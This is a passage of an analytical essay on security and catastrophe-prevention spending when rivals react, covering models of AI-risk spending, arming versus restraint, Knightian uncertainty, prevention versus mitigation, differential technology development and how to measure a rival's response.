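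Shulman and Thornley could reply that their figure of 0.1 percentage points already allows for reactions. To illustrate it, they imagine a large set of worlds like ours and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. But it might also cause a catastrophe in some of the others. If, out of every 1,000 worlds, it prevented a catastrophe in 3 and caused a catastrophe in 2, the net benefit would be 1 in 1,000. They do not estimate the harmful cases, though they acknowledge that experts disagree about the effects of their nuclear proposals.

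The danger of a reaction also varies within the package. About $300 billion of its roughly $320 billion in itemised costs is for pandemics. Shulman and Thornley argue that this part would be worth buying just to prevent pandemics as bad as COVID-19, and testing sewage does not make a natural pandemic more likely. The AI and nuclear measures cost only about $20 billion, but rivals and competitors can react to them. On Ord's figures, AI accounts for about 1.05 points of the decade's risk. If competitors' reactions raised that risk by 4%, the whole package would be worth less than $400 billion. A government should therefore judge each measure separately, so that doubts about an AI programme do not count against a good supply of masks.

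Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, makes the reduction in risk depend on the amount spent. In his baseline case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending one full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. With a life valued at $10 million, the optimal amount in the model is 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with other parameter values. The optimal amount averages 8.1% of GDP across the simulations, though it is zero in a third of them.

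The baseline result recommends spending more than the added safety is worth. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs nearly 1.6 years' GDP, or about $134,000 per person. It cuts the chance of losing a life worth $10 million by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth only $33,000. The model seems to include only one year's lost consumption, although the spending lasts for ten. With all ten years included, the first dollar buys about 40 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount to spend in the baseline case is zero. A large budget is then justified only if the initial risk is higher. If that risk is 5% instead of 1%, the best amount under the corrected formula is about 8% of GDP a year.

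Nobody in the model reacts to the spending, but a response factor of 1.5 would return the baseline risk to 1%. Gilson (2026) reports that Jones nevertheless describes the race between AI companies as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company keeps going because slowing down alone would not prevent a disaster. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) does include competitors who react to one another, but it assumes that safety research advances at a fixed rate, which they cannot change by spending more.

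### Arming or restraint

In *The Terrible "Ifs"* (2008), the political scientist Friedman criticised American officials for treating unlikely threats as certain. He pointed out that it is not worth paying more than $100 to prevent a 1% chance of losing $10,000. He added that hawks, who present themselves as cautious, accept more risk from the dangers that defences create.

Suppose a government must choose between arming and restraint without knowing whether its rival is fearful, as in the spiral model, or aggressive, as in the deterrence model. Arming leaves an 8% risk of war if the rival is fearful and 5% if it is aggressive. Restraint leaves 3% and 20%. If q is the chance that the rival is aggressive, the average risks in percentage points are

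arming: 8 − 3q

restraint: 3 + 17q

The two choices are equally risky when 20q = 5, so restraint is better only if q is below 25%. The threshold is well below half because restraint toward an aggressor adds 15 points of risk, while arming against a fearful rival adds only 5. A government that is 70% sure its rival is only frightened should still arm, if these are its only choices.

These two policies are seldom the only options. A clearly defensive measure, such as fortifying a border, might leave a risk of 4% with a fearful rival and 9% with an aggressive one. It would then be the best of the three policies when q is between about 8% and 50%.

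The government could also restrain itself only for as long as its rival does. Fudenberg and Koh study such a rule for AI companies, in which the leader stops at a chosen distance above the safety threshold and waits until either safety research or its rival catches up. For the two states, the rule's value depends on monitoring. Suppose the government has an 80% chance of detecting an aggressive rival's build-up in time, which would lower the risk from 20% to 5%. Suppose it also has a 10% chance of wrongly accusing a fearful rival and arming, which would raise the risk from 3% to 8%. With poor monitoring, the chance of detection falls to 50% and the chance of a false alarm rises to 20%.

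| Policy | Fearful rival | Aggressive rival | Average if q is 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arming | 8% | 5% | 7.25% |
| Restraint | 3% | 20% | 7.25% |
| Clearly defensive measure | 4% | 9% | 5.25% |
| Conditional restraint, good monitoring | 3.5% | 8% | 4.6% |
| Conditional restraint, poor monitoring | 4% | 12.5% | 6.1% |

At the point where arming and restraint are equally bad, every alternative is better than both. But the defensive measure works only if the rival recognises it as defensive. If a fearful rival mistook the fortifications for preparations to attack, the risk would be 8% instead of 4%. The measure would then be no better than arming against a fearful rival, and worse than arming against an aggressive one.

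### Security budgets when nobody knows the odds

The calculation needs a value for q, and governments may have no good way to find one. Japan's leaders decided on war with the United States only about three months before they attacked in December 1941. An American planner in 1935 could hardly have calculated the probability of a decision that the Japanese had not yet considered.

In *Allocating Security Expenditures under Knightian Uncertainty*, Ben-Gad, Ben-Haim and Peled (2015) propose a method for such cases. Knightian uncertainty is uncertainty without known probabilities. The government starts with its best estimates, however poor, and decides how large a loss it would accept compared with the plan that looks best on those estimates. It then chooses the budget that keeps the loss within that limit for the widest range of errors in the estimates.

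In their example, a country divides its spending between high-technology forces and large traditional ones. The high-technology forces usually limit damage better but are more likely to fail disastrously. Spending figures are shares of GDP.

| Loss the government accepts, as a share of consumption | High-technology forces | Traditional forces | Error in the estimates it can tolerate |
|---|---|---|---|
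| 0% | 4.7% | 3.8% | 0% |
| 5% | 5.8% | 6.6% | 18% |
| 10% | 7.2% | 10.3% | 39% |
| 20% | 11.4% | 22.1% | 107% |

A government that wants more protection against its own mistakes therefore spends more, and most of the increase goes to the forces better at preventing extreme damage. Ben-Gad and colleagues use France's Maginot Line as a warning. Its forts mostly held in 1940, but the German army went through the Ardennes, where Marshal Pétain had said tanks could not pass.

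The advice to spend more depends on how the model treats error. In the model, every kind of defence spending lowers the best estimate of the chance of attack, and the possible error is a fixed proportion of that estimate. For example, forces costing 10% of GDP leave a chance of nearly 40% over a decade, and forces costing 20% leave nearly 30%. If the true chances could be one and a half times these estimates, they could reach about 60% and 45%, so the larger budget still looks safer. The possible error from provocation, however, would grow with the budget. If the chance of attack could be as high as 65% with the larger forces but no higher than 50% with the smaller ones, a government worried about its own mistakes might prefer the smaller ones.

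The method can also lead to arming when provocation is part of the problem. Suppose a government in the earlier example guesses that q is 10% and will accept a risk of up to 8%. Arming keeps the risk within that limit for any value of q, while restraint exceeds it if q is above 29%. The method therefore selects arming, even though at the government's best guess arming leaves a risk of 7.7% and restraint only 4.7%. The defensive measure is a good compromise, since it leaves a risk of 4.5% at the best guess and stays within the limit until q reaches 80%.

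### Preventing losses or reducing them

Ihori and McGuire examine a mistake that governments can make even when they know all the probabilities. In their island example, the dike ministry builds nothing because the food ministry's stockpile has already made flood years comfortable.

Suppose a flood costs 1,000 and the stockpile covers it completely. Higher dikes would cost 10 a year and lower the yearly chance of a flood by 2 percentage points. They would save the food ministry an average of 20 a year, so the island should build them. In general, it should keep raising the dikes until spending 1 more would save only 1 in expected losses. To reach that level, Ihori and McGuire suggest that the government could set both budgets itself, tell each ministry how to adjust to the other, or let one ministry decide knowing how the other will respond. The government could also credit the dike ministry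 with the food ministry's savings.

In the model, allies that share the benefits of security tend to specialise, so that either one provides all of it or each provides one kind. Ihori and McGuire see something like this in the US-Japan alliance, in which American forces mainly make an attack less likely and Japanese forces mainly reduce the harm if one comes. Even identical allies can disagree about who should do what, because one job may cost more than the other.

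Ihori and McGuire argue for more prevention in general, not military prevention in particular. Their argument holds for floods, but the conclusion can reverse for arms because the argument leaves out the rival's reaction. Suppose the 10 buys weapons instead of dikes. The weapons directly lower the chance of a loss of 1,000 by 2 percentage points, but the rival's reaction raises it by 1.5. The saving falls from 20 to 5, which is less than the 10 spent, so the weapons are not worth buying. The stockpile is worth at least as much as before, since the loss is now more likely than the defence ministry expected.

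### Rules for choosing measures

If a government can't easily estimate how a rival will react, it might look for measures that work tolerably well whatever the reaction. One option is to reduce the damage as well as the threat. Food stocks and copies of important data are useful whether the rival is fearful or aggressive.

The rule fails when a rival's own safety depends on being able to do damage. If a nuclear power built shelters for its whole population, its enemy might fear an attack, just as it would if the power built a missile shield over its cities. Shulman and Thornley suggest small refuges to help civilisation recover. These avoid the problem because they would protect too few people to make a war attractive. The rule also doesn't help with a disaster that leaves no survivors.

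Another rule is to favour measures that cannot be used to attack. Wastewater monitoring is a good example, though a network covering the United States would cost an estimated $18.4 billion to set up and $10.4 billion a year to run.

But a state sometimes needs to be able to attack in order to deter, because a force that can only defend its own territory gives an aggressor little reason to leave the state's allies alone. France had promised to help Poland, but it had fortified its border with Germany with the Maginot Line and prepared its army mainly for defence. When Germany attacked Poland in September 1939, the French army made only a brief advance into Germany.

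The most ambitious rule is about the order in which technologies arrive. Nick Bostrom proposed in 2002 that societies should try to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers posed by other technologies. In *Differential Technology Development* (2022), Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues turned this into a principle for research funding. They recommend considering how technologies affect one another's risks, and prioritising safety features, defences and less dangerous substitutes.

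The principle has a clear advantage over trying to ban a technology forever, because even a small change in timing can help. Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in 10 years and a complete defence against it in 15, and each year without the defence carries a 2% chance of catastrophe. The total risk over those five years is 9.6%. Bringing the defence forward by three years leaves only two years without it and cuts the total risk to 4%.

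The same research may also bring the danger forward. If the dangerous technology also arrives three years earlier, the gap is still five years and the research has not reduced the risk. If it arrives four years earlier, the gap grows to six years and the risk to 11.4%. Critics of training from human feedback fear something like this, because a method meant to make AI safer may also have sped up its development. For asteroid deflection, the principle doesn't even give an order for developing the technologies, because the same device could prevent an impact or cause one.

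Slowing the dangerous technology avoids this problem but may be expensive. Shulman and Thornley give the example of paying researchers large salaries to do other things, which they say would burden present citizens too much for a democracy to keep doing it.

### Measuring a response before paying for it

In Shulman and Thornley's main calculation, the decision depends on whether the response factor is above or below 1.02. The catastrophes have never happened, so researchers cannot use them to measure the factor, but they can measure behaviour that could lead to them, such as attempted attacks, rivals' weapons orders and the pace at which competitors release new systems.

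Where there are many possible targets, a government can choose at random which ones to protect first. It should also count attacks on the unprotected targets, since attackers may move there, and compare both groups with places too far away for attackers to move to. If about 100 attempted break-ins are expected in each group, chance alone will typically produce a difference of about 14 between them, which would hide a 10% rise. The trial would need about 1,600 expected attempts in each group to have a good chance of detecting that rise.

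A government with one main rival cannot run a trial like this, but it can buy protection in stages. Suppose a programme costs $400 billion and is equally likely to be worth $900 billion or $100 billion, depending on how the rival reacts. Committing to the whole programme at once gives an average gain of $100 billion. Adding a first stage that costs an extra $40 billion and reveals the reaction raises the average gain to $210 billion, because the government can cancel the rest if the reaction is bad. It should decide in advance which reactions would make it stop, since officials who have already spent money on the programme will be tempted to explain away a bad one.

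The government can also learn before committing by gathering better intelligence about the rival. In the choice between arming and restraint, suppose q is 25% and the government's intelligence identifies either kind of rival correctly 80% of the time. If the government arms only when its intelligence indicates an aggressor, the average risk is 5%, compared with 7.25% if it always arms or never does. This risk is slightly lower than with the defensive measure, and intelligence may cost far less than an army.

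Laboratory games could also help show which reactions to expect. Fernández Domingos and Han found that players in their race responded to each other's unsafe choices. In a new version, researchers could give one player in some pairs a visible safety improvement and compare how recklessly the other player behaves with and without it. Replacing people with language models would make the experiment cheaper, but the models in *Humans Are More Diverse* used more extreme strategies than people did, so they are a poor guide to the size of a human response.

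Small trials can mislead when the reaction depends on scale. A rival may ignore ten interceptors but respond to a thousand. Small trials can also understate the benefit of a larger programme. In Trammell's model with a ceiling on use, early safety work lowers the chance of survival and later work raises it, so a funder who stopped after the first disappointing result would miss that benefit.

A rival that knows it is part of a test also has a reason to exaggerate. If loud objections might get a missile shield cancelled, the rival will object loudly whether or not it intends to build anything. The missiles and submarines it builds are better evidence, but once they exist, they may be difficult to get rid of.
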